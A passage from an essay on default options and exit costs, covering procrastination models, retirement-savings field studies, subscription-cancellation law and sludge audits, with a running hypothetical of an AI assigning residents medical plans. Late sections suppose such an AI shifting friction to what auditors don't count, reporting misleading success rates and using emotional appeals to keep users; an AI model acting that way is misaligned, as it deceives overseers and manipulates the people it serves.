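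Offering more choice can also make people delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe an employee who might invest in her company's pension plan immediately if it had a single fund, but who puts it off when there are several because she keeps intending to work out which is best. Suppose the resident can switch to a plan her neighbour likes, which would take £1 worth of effort and bring her an estimated 80p a day. If that were her only alternative, she would switch today, since she would accept up to about £1.87 worth of effort to do so. Now suppose she could instead put £10 worth of effort into comparing every plan and gain £1 a day. The comparison is worth more over a year, so she plans to make it tomorrow, and she never does. Even if she can switch twice, she doesn't make the quick switch in the meantime, because she expects it to last only until tomorrow and values one day of it at 56p, which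 is less than the £1 of effort.

Important decisions can suffer more than trivial ones, because people plan to do a more thorough job when more is at stake.

There is some field evidence that people who delay one decision also leave other defaults alone. Brown and Previtero (2014), in *Procrastination, Present-Biased Preferences, and Financial Behaviors*, classified people as procrastinators if they chose their health plan on the last permitted day. These people took longer to join their employer's pension plan, contributed less and more often kept the default investments. This fits the theory, but people who are very busy or uninterested in money might behave the same way.

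### Leaving without knowing whether one gains

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar doubt that many people procrastinate over ticking a box. The formula supports them, since a cost of 10p for a click that brings £1 a day is far below the £2.33 limit. They think people put off finding out which option suits them, which takes much longer. But a person who has put off finding out may still click. The resident who wouldn't make a £1 switch to her neighbour's plan for a single day's benefit would switch immediately if it cost 10p. She would then have left the default on her neighbour's word, while still putting off comparing the plans.

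Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar use a numerical example to show that what they call uninformed opting out can be rational. People can have one of two arrangements, High or Low. High might be a medical plan with broader cover and a higher price. Low is worth 0 units to everyone, while High is worth -10 to 60% of people and 20 to the other 40%. Opting out has a mechanical cost of 1.

Suppose first that people know which group they belong to. If Low is the default, the 40% who prefer High leave, and the average result is 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6. If High is the default, the 60% who prefer Low leave, and the average is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4. Everyone ends up with the right arrangement either way, but Low is slightly better because fewer people bear the opt-out cost of 1.

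Now suppose that people know the percentages but not their own group. High is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2 to them on average. If Low is the default, they all switch, because they expect to gain 2 from High and lose only 1 to the trouble of switching. If High is the default, they all stay. Either way, everyone gets High, which is wrong for 60% of them. When Low is the default, each person in that 60% loses 11 units, 10 because High doesn't suit her and 1 from switching.

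People can also pay to find out which group they are in. Under a Low default, they average 7.6 if they know and 1 if they don't, so finding out is worth 6.6. Under a High default, they average 7.4 if they know and 2 if they don't, so it is worth 5.4. What they do therefore depends on the price of finding out:

| Cost of finding out one's group | Share who leave a Low default | Share who leave a High default | Better default |
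|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.4 | 40%, all informed | 60%, all informed | Low |
| 5.4 to 5.6 | 40%, all informed | None | Low |
| 5.6 to 6.6 | 40%, all informed | None | High |
| Above 6.6 | 100%, none informed | None | High |

When the cost is between 5.4 and 5.6, people who don't know their group would rather have High, but Low is the better default because it gives them a reason to find out. At a cost of 5.5, they average 7.6 − 5.5 = 2.1 under Low, compared with 2 if they stay with High without finding out.

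High information costs can keep people in a default, although Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that only high mechanical costs do. In their own example, 60% of people leave a High default when it is easy to find out whether it suits them, and none leave when it is hard. Under a Low default, the same change raises the share who leave from 40% to 100%. When information is hard to get, the number of people who leave is therefore very weak evidence of how many the default suits. An observer who saw everyone leave the Low default might conclude that people had examined and rejected it, when nobody had examined it and most would have been better off staying.

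Mistaken beliefs can reverse the pattern. Suppose people think that 80% of them belong to the group that High harms, when the true figure is 60%. High now seems to be worth −4 on average. If finding out costs too much, they all stay when Low is the default and all opt out when High is, even though their real interests have not changed. Whoever shapes their beliefs can therefore change how many people keep a default without changing the opt-out procedure. Cheaper information does not always help, because people can overrate it. Someone who thinks that advice worth 10 units is worth 20 will refuse to pay 25 for it but will pay 15, and so lose 5.

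Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's main real-world example is American bank overdrafts. Banks used to let customers with empty accounts keep paying by debit card and charged them a hefty fee. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve changed the default so that customers didn't have this service unless they asked for it. Of the people who overdrew often, whom the regulators most wanted to protect, 45% opted out of the new default to get the service back. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar consider these decisions largely uninformed. The 45% figure alone doesn't show this, since some customers may have known the fees and still preferred paying them to having a card refused. But banks had a strong interest in telling customers about the benefits of the service and little interest in explaining what it might cost them. Willis studied the same rule in *When Nudges Fail* and warned that the people who opt out of a protective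 default may be the ones who would benefit from it most.

A trusted default-setter can have the opposite effect, making both checking and leaving rare. In the earlier example with the 60% and 40% groups, suppose an AI gives 95% of each group the arrangement that suits them, and people know this. Of every 1,000 people, it puts 590 in Low, and only 20 of those would be better off with High. For someone in Low, finding out her group is now worth 20/590 × 19, or about 0.64 units, down from 6.6. For someone in High, it is worth about 0.66. If the effort of finding out outweighs these gains, nobody checks and nobody leaves, including the 50 people in every 1,000 whom the AI has put in the wrong arrangement. People still do well on average, getting 7.3 units each with no effort.

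People who trust whoever set a default rarely opt out, even if opting out takes one click. They behave the same way when their trust is misplaced. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar make this point about an employer who knows each employee's circumstances and sets their pension defaults to benefit itself. An employee who believes that the employer has her interests at heart neither looks into the default nor leaves it, and she ends up worse off.

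## How strongly defaults hold people

Exit costs, procrastination and trust can all keep people in a default, but how many people they keep there varies widely from case to case. One measure of this is the default gap, the difference between the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default and the share who do when it is not. For car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, the gap was 55 percentage points.

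### How to read a default gap

Suppose the AI assigns medical plan A to everyone in one region and plan B to everyone in another, and 90% of residents end up in plan A in the first region but only 40% in the second. If the regions are alike and nobody rejects a plan merely because the AI assigned it, then 40% of residents would take plan A in either region and 10% would take plan B. The other 50%, which is the gap between the two regions, end up in whichever plan the AI gave them.

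The gap between the regions is a better measure of a default's hold than the share of people who stay. In the first region 90% stay, but 40 of every 90 would have switched to plan A if it had not been the default. The gap can also understate how many people follow a default. If 55% of residents always followed the default and another 5% always left it, the regions would still differ by only 50 points, because each person who always leaves offsets one who follows.

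### Savings plans

The best-known field measurement comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), which studied the 401(k) plan at a large American health care and insurance company. A 401(k) is a workplace retirement account with tax advantages. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or phone to join, and had to choose how much to save and where to invest it. The company then began to enrol new employees automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they declined. After 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of people hired in the year before the change were participating in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after.

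These employees were not randomly assigned, but the two groups were similar in most respects. The company had also abolished a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have raised participation by itself. Madrian and Shea checked this by comparing two groups of employees who had to sign up for themselves but had waited different lengths of time. About 49% of each group had joined, so the waiting period probably mattered little.

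The default also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. If automatic enrolment had only brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, at most 53% of the new employees would have been saving exactly 3%, but 65% were. About 12% of employees seem to have been saving at a rate they would not have picked. For most of them the rate was probably too low, since three quarters of the participants who had signed up unprompted saved 6% or more.

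*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a randomized experiment with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. The company gave each of them a savings account linked to their salary. A lottery set the default contribution at 5% of salary for half of them and at zero for the rest. A second lottery decided whether the employer would add nothing, 25% or 50% to whatever they saved over six months. To change their contribution rate, employees only had to tell the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message. After two months, participation was 40 percentage points higher among those who started at 5%, across all top-up levels. Changing the default raised participation about as much as the 50% top-up did.

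In 2013, the German government changed the pension default for "mini-jobs", which then paid at most €450 a month. Workers had previously needed to return a one-page form to join the public pension scheme, but after the change, those starting a new mini-job were enrolled unless they returned a form to opt out. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026) compared people who started such jobs just before and just after the change. The workers did not have to choose investments or a contribution rate, and their employers paid the same whether or not they joined.

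| Option | Share who have it when it is the default | Share who have it when it is not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any saving in the US plan (Madrian and Shea) | 86% | 37% | 49 |
| Saving exactly 3% in the US plan's default fund (Madrian and Shea) | 61% | 1% | 60 |
| Afghan account, no top-up (Blumenstock and colleagues) | 48% | 1% | 47 |
| Afghan account, 50% top-up (Blumenstock and colleagues) | 86% | 57% | 29 |
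| German pension, first month of a mini-job (Bucher-Koenen and colleagues) | About 29% | About 6% | 23 |

The two American rows describe the same employees, so the size of a gap depends on how narrowly the option is defined. It also depends on how much people stand to gain. In Afghanistan the gap shrank as the top-up grew, because more people opted in. In Germany it was smallest for the workers who had least to gain from the pension, because they opted out. Both results make sense if a default has most influence when neither option is obviously better.

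The effect of automatic enrolment varies even more across other savings schemes. Laibson, Madrian and Choi reviewed earlier research and found that it raised participation by 26 to 91 percentage points. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) used a meta-analysis to investigate why some defaults hold people better than others. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite that study to argue against treating defaults as a cure for every problem.

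### What staying implies about the exit cost

If people leave a default only when the gain exceeds the exit cost, economists can estimate that cost from the number who stay. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) did this in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* for three American companies that had changed their default savings rates. They first estimated what saving was worth to workers, using the number who saved exactly up to the point where the employer stopped contributing. Workers who respond strongly to the price of saving tend to stop there. They then estimated how large an exit cost would explain how many workers stayed at the default rate.

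About 40% of workers behaved as if opting out of the default were free. Among the rest, the implied cost of opting out for someone earning $40,000 a year had a median of over $2,200 and a mean of over $3,200. These figures are implausibly large. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that a typical employee would give up even $100 to avoid making a choice about her pension.

Present bias can shrink the figure, but in Bernheim and colleagues' model it has to be extreme. For the average cost to fall to about $25 or $30, a worker who understood her present bias would have to value anything in the future at a hundredth of its worth. If she valued it at a more ordinary three quarters (β = 0.75), she would have to be almost completely unaware of her bias, and Bernheim and colleagues think she would notice it after failing to act for a year. This doesn't rule out procrastination, because in O'Donoghue and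 Rabin's model a person who even slightly misjudges her present bias can put some tasks off indefinitely.

Bernheim and colleagues prefer a different explanation, anchoring, in which the default changes the savings rate that seems right to people. If exit costs held people at the default, few should choose the rates next to it, because a worker whose ideal rate is 4% gains little by leaving a default of 3%. Anchoring draws everyone some way towards the default, so it produces a crowd there without emptying the neighbouring rates. When they allowed for anchoring, the implied cost for the same worker fell to $37 at the median and $54 at the mean. The model with anchoring fitted the data only slightly better, so the main argument for it is that these costs are more believable.

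A more recent estimate lies in between. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from over 100 American retirement plans and a British survey panel, and put the cost at about $250. This is lower than the thousands of dollars in earlier work because, Choukhmane explains, a worker who fails to join this year can make up for it by saving more later. She loses less by staying out than a model of a single decision would suggest, so a smaller cost is enough to explain why she stays out.

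These differences can change which policy is best. Goldin and Reck calculated from 401(k) data that active choice is better than the default that the fewest employees would leave only if the part of the opt-out cost that reduces employees' welfare is below about $120 to $180. Active choice would therefore be better if that part were $50 but not if it were $250, although the estimates come from different models and may not be strictly comparable. To learn how hard it is for residents to leave an AI's default, it would be better to time them and ask them than to infer the difficulty from how many stay.

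### When people have to choose again

When a bank replaces a payment card, it accidentally reverses the default on subscriptions charged to the old card. They now stop unless the customer supplies the new details. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large payment card network to study how this affected subscriptions to ten services. The economist Tim Harford (2023), describing an earlier draft in *Netflix and bill*, wrote that cancellations "soar", from 2% in a typical month to at least 8%. In the published version, Einav and colleagues estimate that the obstacles to cancelling, whether inattention or the trouble involved, roughly double sellers' revenue from a given group of initial subscribers.

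Some of the customers who dropped out probably would have kept the service if they hadn't had to type in a new card number. The share leaving each month also wouldn't be 8% if companies asked customers to renew monthly, because the people who leave when a card is replaced include many who had lost interest at various earlier times. Still, NBER's summary of the research, *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, says retention returned to its earlier downward trend after the drop, with no sign that many customers had lapsed by mistake and come back.

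In a discussion of the paper, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He adds that the right response depends on why they don't cancel. A reminder would help someone who has forgotten her subscription, but someone who dreads the cancellation call needs an easier procedure.

The Afghan experiment also ended with a fresh choice. After six months the employer stopped its top-ups, and the researchers required every employee to say whether they wanted to save from then on. Of the 161 employees who had started at zero with no top-up, only one had opted in during the first two pay periods. When they had to answer yes or no, 34% of those still taking part chose to save, again without a top-up. Some may have changed their minds after watching colleagues save for six months, but it is hard to believe that they had all been content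 to save nothing at the start.

Among employees who had started at 5% with no top-up, 50% chose to continue. The gap had fallen from 47 points to 16. Inertia cannot explain the remaining 16, because everyone had to answer. Blumenstock and colleagues found that employees who had saved by default were less likely to say they were too short of money to save, and considered saving more important. A default can therefore create some of the agreement people later express with it.

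### Defaults that people leave

Most of the German workers opted out of the pension immediately. Among those whom Bucher-Koenen and colleagues could follow through jobs that began under each default, 63% never enrolled under either one, and 17% always followed the default. Enrolling cost a worker on €450 a month about €17.50, and the return was poor for most, so a one-page form was only a small obstacle to opting out. After a year in the job, the enrollment gap between the defaults had fallen to 16 points, mainly because workers who stayed longer were more likely to have enrolled under the old rules too, not because people opted out late.

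A default's effect on people's savings can fade even when they never leave it. Choukhmane found that the gains from automatic enrolment were clear after 12 months but modest after 36, because workers who had not been enrolled caught up. His model predicts that the long-term effect on wealth is negligible except for the lowest earners. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues summarise another reason the effect shrinks, which Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller than We Thought?*. Workers take money out of their accounts when they change employer. Measuring participation alone would therefore exaggerate how much a default had changed people's savings.

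The burden of leaving a default is, on its own, a poor guide to how many people will leave. Since 2021 Estonians have been able to leave the country's funded pension scheme and withdraw everything. According to Ortec Finance's presentation *Behavioural aspects of wealth and retirement planning*, more than 40% have cashed out, although they lose 20% to tax. The presentation cites research by Reinson, Post and Uusberg that links early withdrawal to distrust of institutions. Having to text the personnel office is a far smaller burden than losing a fifth of one's savings, yet it was enough to keep hundreds of Afghan employees in their default.

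Willis calls defaults that fail to hold people "slippery". Her main example is the American overdraft rule, under which 45% of frequent overdrafters asked to have the service back. That was a serious failure to protect them, but the default probably still changed the outcome for more than half of the group. Nearly all of them had presumably had the service while it was the default, which would make the gap in enrollment between the two defaults about 55 points, larger than the gap in participation at Madrian and Shea's company.

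Pressure from the banks may explain why so many customers left the default, but the German case shows that people can readily leave a default without such pressure, since employers there had nothing to gain either way.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that even retirement defaults hold people only weakly. They report that about 60% of employees left the traditional default of saving nothing, and that a similar share left the common default of 3%, especially over time. They believe that much of this opting out was uninformed. That is plausible, but an employee can be right that 3% is too little for her without knowing exactly how much would be enough.

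### Who stays

At Madrian and Shea's company, the default made the most difference to the lowest paid. When employees had to sign up for themselves, participation ranged from 13% in one pay band to 68% in another. Under automatic enrolment, it was between 80% and 95% in every band. That was at least 67 points higher in the band that had started lowest, and at most 27 points higher in the band that had started highest. The difference was 59 points for black employees and 45 for white employees. Among employees earning less than $20,000, 74% kept the exact contribution rate and fund the company had picked, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000.

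One reason may be that delay costs high earners more, since the tax advantage grows with income. Low earners would then stay because they had less to gain by acting, not because they found it harder. The pattern also didn't appear in Afghanistan, where the gap was about the same at every level of pay, although all the employees were salaried and most were better off than the average Afghan.

Knowledge seems to matter more consistently. About a quarter of the German workers were wrong about whether they were in the pension scheme, and the default had almost twice as much effect on them as on the rest. About half of the workers were short of ready cash, which is a good reason not to lock money into a low-yielding pension, but these workers were not significantly more likely to opt out. As a result, about half of those enrolled under the new default may have needed the money sooner.

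Who stays with a default also depends on which option is the default. Goda, Levy, Manchester and colleagues (2020) linked retirement accounts to survey answers in *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?*. When employees had to sign up, financial literacy was an important predictor of whether they made active choices. Under automatic enrolment, present bias was the most significant behavioural trait. Reversing a default may therefore change which people end up in an option they don't want, as well as how many.

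### What a gap cannot show

In the regions described earlier, 90% of residents have plan A when it is the default and 40% have it when it is not. This example assumes that the 40% who would take plan A anyway really prefer it. The other 50% take whichever plan the AI makes the default, so the gap is 50 points regardless of which plan they would pick if asked. If all of them would pick plan A, then everyone in plan A when it is the default has the plan they want. If all of them would pick plan B, only 40 of every 90 people in plan A do, or 44%.

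People may follow a default because they are indifferent, trust whoever set it, never noticed it, or keep meaning to change it. Some may clearly prefer the option they were given, but not strongly enough to apply for it. A Dutch study, *Heterogeneous default effects on retirement saving*, tested one default that suspended people's pension contributions for three years and another that doubled them. Each raised the share of people taking that option by 22 percentage points, from under 10%. Different groups accounted for the two effects, and some of those who followed each default may already have been leaning that way, so the results don't show that people will go along with any default.

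Blumenstock and colleagues ran several further experiments to tell these reasons apart. Trust could not have mattered much, because the employees knew that a lottery had set their savings rates. Only six employees deliberately chose 5%, while most who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. Inattention did not explain much either. When the researchers texted 224 employees their current rate and the number to call to change it, six changed it.

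A phone consultation did better. Of 469 employees selected to receive the offer, 54 changed their rate, and 47 of those had asked for help working out what they would save at different rates. Employees with stronger present bias were also more likely to keep the rate they had. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people put off the mental effort of planning. Their evidence supports this for some employees, but nearly nine in ten of those selected for the consultation didn't switch, and only about 41% of employees showed any present bias. Asked why they had stayed, people most often said that they couldn't save, didn't want to take part or were satisfied, and for many of them these may have been the real reasons.

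Other evidence points more clearly to procrastination. In a 2001 survey at a large American employer, described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, 68% of employees said they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon. Only 3% did, so most of those who planned to save more kept their old rate despite wanting to change it.

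Trust is harder to judge, because even well-founded trust can leave people exposed to bad defaults. In De Haan and Linde's experiment in *Good nudge lullaby*, people who had faced good defaults were more likely to follow later ones than people who had faced random defaults, and they made worse decisions as a result. Residents whose AI had chosen well for years might do the same. If the default gap in medical plans widened over that time, the plans might have come to suit residents better, or residents might have stopped checking them.

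## Legal and practical tests of easy exit

A default gap doesn't show whether people stay because they are content or because leaving is hard. Consumer and data protection laws address the difficulty of leaving directly. Some rules require leaving to be as easy as joining, some forbid penalties for refusing, and others specify how the exit must be designed. Any of them could apply to a resident who wants to leave the medical plan an AI chose for her, but none covers everything that might keep her there.

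### Leaving as easily as joining

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of the legal grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent" (*Art. 7 GDPR*, gdpr-info.eu). Suppose a music festival sells tickets online and lets buyers agree to marketing emails with one click, but they can withdraw only by ringing a call centre on a working day between 8am and 5pm. The festival breaks the rule even though the call is free, because buyers could agree at any hour without speaking to anybody.

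New York City has applied the same test of symmetry to subscriptions since 1 October 2026. *Notice of Adoption* (2026), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires sellers to let subscribers cancel at any time, through the same medium they used to join and with a mechanism that is just as easy to use. The rule would stop a newspaper from signing up a New Yorker online and then expecting them to telephone London to cancel, as one did with Thaler.

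Under a symmetry test, an inspector doesn't have to decide how many minutes of trouble are reasonable, because the sign-up process sets the standard. But a pure symmetry test has no upper limit, so if joining a plan takes two hours of forms, leaving it can lawfully take two hours as well. A business could even comply by making its sign-up process worse. Most won't, because they would lose customers, but an AI that assigns people to plans doesn't face that risk.

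New York City's rule partly closes this gap. It forbids sellers to obstruct or unreasonably delay a cancellation, no matter how hard it was to join. Sellers must also let people who signed up in person cancel online. *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, notes that New York State's law would accept a telephone number instead.

Exit is harder to compare with entry when people never chose to join. The resident did nothing to enter her default plan, so no exit could be as easy. Another possible test is to compare leaving the plan with returning to it. An AI that demands two hours of forms from people who leave but takes them back with one click would fail. It would pass if both directions took two hours, although people who wanted to leave the default would still face forms that people happy with it would not. The city goes further when a seller ships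 subscription goods without the customer's consent. She may keep them as a gift, so she owes nothing if she does nothing. That rule can't help with medical cover, because the resident has to be in some plan.

Present bias can also keep people from leaving a service even when leaving takes no more effort than joining. Suppose joining takes 5 units of effort and brings 6 units of enjoyment the same evening, while leaving takes the same effort and saves 6 units of money over the following months. A person who values later benefits at 70% will join, because she gains 1 unit. She won't leave, because the saving feels worth only 4.2 units, less than the 5 units of effort.

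A subscriber also has to remember that she is subscribed. New York requires sellers to send a reminder between 15 and 45 days before the cancellation deadline, but only if the first paid term lasted at least a year and the renewal lasts at least six months. Sellers must send a reminder about a trial only if it lasts more than a month. Thaler's one-month trial, followed by monthly payments, would have required neither reminder.

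The city's fines start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. Sellers who break the rule must also refund whatever they charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel. The refund removes the profit from stalling customers who try to cancel, but sellers can still profit from customers who are put off by the process and never try. TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports the city's estimate that the rule will save $21.5 million to $162.5 million a year. The range is so wide that it is a weak guide to how much unwanted subscriptions cost New Yorkers.

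The rule exempts banks, alarm companies and every business that the state's Department of Financial Services regulates. That department supervises insurers, so an insurer's medical plan would probably be exempt.

### The federal rule and the Amazon settlement

In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced a final nationwide rule that would have required cancelling any kind of subscription, in any medium, to be at least as easy as signing up. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule back to a first notice in 2019 and reports that the commissioners adopted it by three votes to two.

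On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, a federal appeals court struck down the rule. The FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires when a rule's effects will exceed $100 million a year. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the agency argued that any such mistake was harmless, but the court called the procedural failings "fatal". The judges did not decide whether it was fair to require symmetry from sellers. The FTC reopened the process in March 2026 and took comments until 13 April, but TechSpot reported that it had announced no replacement by 2 October.

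Sellers still have legal duties. Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission's Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) points out that state laws survived the ruling, as did the FTC's original rule of 1973 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The 1973 rule covers only schemes like the old book clubs, which announced a shipment and sent it unless the member declined. The broader 2010 act requires online sellers to disclose their terms, obtain express consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

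"Simple" is an absolute standard, so a seller can't excuse a long cancellation process by pointing to a long sign-up. It would also work for a default that nobody signed up for. But people can disagree about what is simple, and a seller may not learn that its process is too long until somebody sues.

In September 2025, two months after losing its rule, the FTC obtained a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon. The agency had accused the company of misleading customers into joining Prime, its subscription for delivery and streaming, and of making it needlessly difficult to cancel. The size of the payment gives other large sellers a reason to shorten their cancellation procedures. But a settlement binds only the parties to it, so it sets no general limit on how many pages or clicks a seller may require to cancel.

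### Refusing without a penalty

The resident who leaves her plan with one click and then waits longer for appointments would have no complaint under a symmetry test, but the GDPR has a separate test that fits her case. Under Recital 42, part of the explanatory text before the regulation's articles, consent is not free if a person is "unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment" (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a guide from the European Data Protection Board, puts the burden on the organisation to prove that people can refuse without suffering for it. A website that hides its content until visitors accept cookies therefore fails the test.

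Whether someone has suffered a detriment depends on what we compare her position with. Suppose a fitness app asks to use a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. A user agrees, later withdraws her consent, and finds that half the app has stopped working. That is a detriment, so her consent was never valid. Now suppose a shop sends personalised discounts to customers who share their tastes. A customer who stops sharing goes back to the discounts everyone gets. She has lost a bonus but is no worse off than if she had never agreed, so European regulators accept this arrangement.

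For the resident, the matching comparison is with a similar patient who was in the other plan from the start. An AI could make that comparison uninformative by making the other plan bad for everybody in it. Regulators have addressed a similar move by companies. A company that makes its service conditional on unnecessary data use can defend itself by offering an equivalent service without that data use, but it must provide the service itself and cannot send people to a competitor. A similar rule for medical plans would require the AI to maintain an alternative of similar quality, which is a much stronger duty than letting people leave.

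Maintaining an alternative to the default could also be expensive. Suppose the alternative plan has fixed costs of £1 million a year. With 10,000 members, that is £100 each, but if most drift into the default and only 100 remain, it is £10,000 each. The AI would then have to subsidise the plan heavily or let it decline. If it declined, residents who had left the default would get worse care, even though nobody meant to punish them.

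The no-detriment test has two other weaknesses. An organisation may insist on data that its service needs, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. An AI could say that it needs a resident's full medical record to treat her safely, and she would find that hard to check. Withdrawal may also change very little, even when it is easy and carries no penalty. An organisation must stop whatever it was doing on the basis of her consent, but it may still hold most of her data on another legal ground, such as a contract.

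### An exit that the law designs

Lawmakers can also specify how exit must work. Shoppers in the EU have long had 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. The final text of a directive from the Council of the EU (2023) now requires anyone who sells through a website or app to display a function labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The customer enters or confirms her name, the contract and where to send a receipt, then presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal. The seller must promptly send her a receipt with the date and time. If she has already logged in, she shouldn't need to identify herself again.

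The second button guards against accidental clicks, and the receipt protects her if the seller later denies that she asked.

Germany proposed the mandatory withdrawal button for webshops, drawing on a cancellation button that German law already required, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. The requirement has applied since 19 June 2026, though not everywhere on time. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported shortly before that date that Belgium had not passed the necessary law.

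An inspector can check for such a button without studying the sign-up process or interviewing customers, so the test would work for a plan that the AI had assigned. Its main limit is that the seller has to show the button only during the withdrawal period, so it doesn't help a subscriber who loses interest in the sixth month. A resident may not learn whether a medical plan suits her until she falls ill, which will usually be after the fourteenth day.

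A closing date does help people who already know they want to leave. Like the monthly window for changing plans, it penalizes delay, so they are less likely to keep putting it off. But it shuts out those who realize only afterwards that they want to leave.

### Counting steps, minutes and people who give up

Sunstein (2020) proposed in *Sludge Audits* that companies, universities and government agencies regularly catalogue the costs of their own sludge and decide what to remove. He argued that institutions underestimate the harm because they overlook people's biases and limited attention. The experiment with the posted claim form supports him, since even the people who had to post the form greatly overestimated their chances of doing so, and an institution that relied on their forecasts would have thought it harmless.

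An audit of a two-hour opt-out might record how long each step takes and how many people give up at that step. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Step | Minutes | Residents who start it | Residents who finish it | Share who give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| List past treatment | 40 | 900 | 600 | 33% |
| Wait on the telephone | 60 | 600 | 330 | 45% |
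| Confirm the request | 10 | 330 | 300 | 9% |

Only 300 of the 1,000 residents manage to opt out. If the AI removed the list of past treatment, and people behaved the same way at the other steps, about 450 would finish. If it removed the telephone queue instead, about 545 would. Removing the queue first is therefore better, although the list may be easier to criticize because the AI already has the information. These forecasts are probably a little high, because people who would have given up in the queue may also be quicker to give up at the next step.

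The audit would miss everyone who never found the form. If another 3,000 residents wanted to leave but didn't know where to start, the AI could truthfully report that 30% of applicants succeed, even though only 7.5% of those who wanted to leave had done so. An auditor would have to survey people who never applied. She would also have to ask those who gave up why they stopped, because some will have changed their minds. The count also ends when the request goes through, so it leaves out any longer waits for care afterwards.

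A default-setter that knows what the auditor counts can move the friction to something the auditor doesn't count. It could cut the form to a single page while making the description of the other plan harder to understand. The auditor would record fewer steps and minutes, but the number of people leaving might not change.

### AI features that arrive switched on

Software companies have given many people AI features they never signed up for by adding them to products those people already used. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples from 53 apps and other interfaces over four months, starting in September 2024. Users could not remove Snapchat's AI assistant from the top of their conversation list, or turn off the AI comments that the sports app Strava added to their workouts. YouTube let viewers switch off automatic dubbing on each video, but the researchers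 found no setting that switched it off permanently. Google Play offered to turn a feature off only temporarily. On X, users who didn't want the company to train AI on their data had to go through five steps to reach the setting.

The researchers gathered these examples from their own apps, from friends and from followers on social media, so the collection doesn't show how common such designs are. They also regard wider use of AI as environmentally harmful, and they count bright icons and prominent buttons against a product. A bright icon may attract attention without making a feature harder to refuse. The missing off switches are stronger evidence, whatever one thinks of AI, because they leave users no way to refuse the feature. Companies may have changed some of these designs since.

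Cancellation laws do little for such users because they deal with whole contracts. Someone can leave Snapchat to escape its assistant, but she will leave her conversations behind too. The EU's directive allows sellers to let a customer withdraw from part of an order, but does not require it. Data protection law is stricter on this point. For example, the EDPB says that a photo-editing app that asks for a user's location and for permission to show her targeted advertising should let her refuse both and still edit her photos.

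An AI that assigned a medical plan, a job, a home and a budget as one package could make it simple to leave it entirely, but a resident who wanted only a different doctor would have to give up her home to get one. Real deference would require a separate exit for each part. Separate exits can take more work, since someone who had to go through five steps in each of ten products would face fifty steps. The AI could also offer a single switch for everything, which would avoid that work but turn off features the person liked.

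A refusal also has to last. Beignon and colleagues point out that companies can change online software overnight for all users, and ask how anyone can trust that today's off switch will still be there tomorrow. New York requires sellers to give at least five business days' notice of a material change to a subscription, which gives people a chance to leave but doesn't preserve their earlier choice. If the AI put residents back in its preferred plan every January, and leaving took two hours each time, a resident who refused for 40 years would spend 80 hours leaving.

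Products that talk can also try to persuade people to stay when they ask to leave. New York lets a seller answer a cancellation request with a discount or with information about what cancelling will mean, provided that this doesn't obstruct or unreasonably delay the customer. It forbids false statements about the consequences, which would cover the lie that the resident's doctor had retired. It would probably not stop a chatbot that knew a user was lonely from answering her request with a true, well-chosen sentence about how much they had talked that winter, since the sentence adds no step and hardly any time. An auditor could detect the sentence's effect by withholding it from a random half of the people who ask to leave, but would still have to judge whether those it persuaded had learned something useful or had merely felt guilty.

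### Agents that opt out for people

A person who dreads the forms might hand them to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. If the agent can do all the work of a two-hour procedure, she spends only the time it takes to ask. Someone who would indefinitely put off a form that takes £10 worth of effort might ask an agent today, because asking takes perhaps 20p worth. Sludge would then mainly deter residents who had no agent or didn't trust one.

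The default-setter might refuse to deal with the agent. New York's rule forbids sellers to obstruct requests "by a consumer" but does not mention software acting for her, which leaves room for dispute. Sellers would have a legitimate reason to be careful, because an agent with permission to cancel a medical plan looks much like a stranger trying to cancel it. The resident could solve this by registering her agent in advance, as long as registration didn't require another two-hour form.

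To protect the resident, confirmation requests would also need to go to her rather than to her agent. The EU requires a second button to prevent accidental withdrawals, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will press both buttons.

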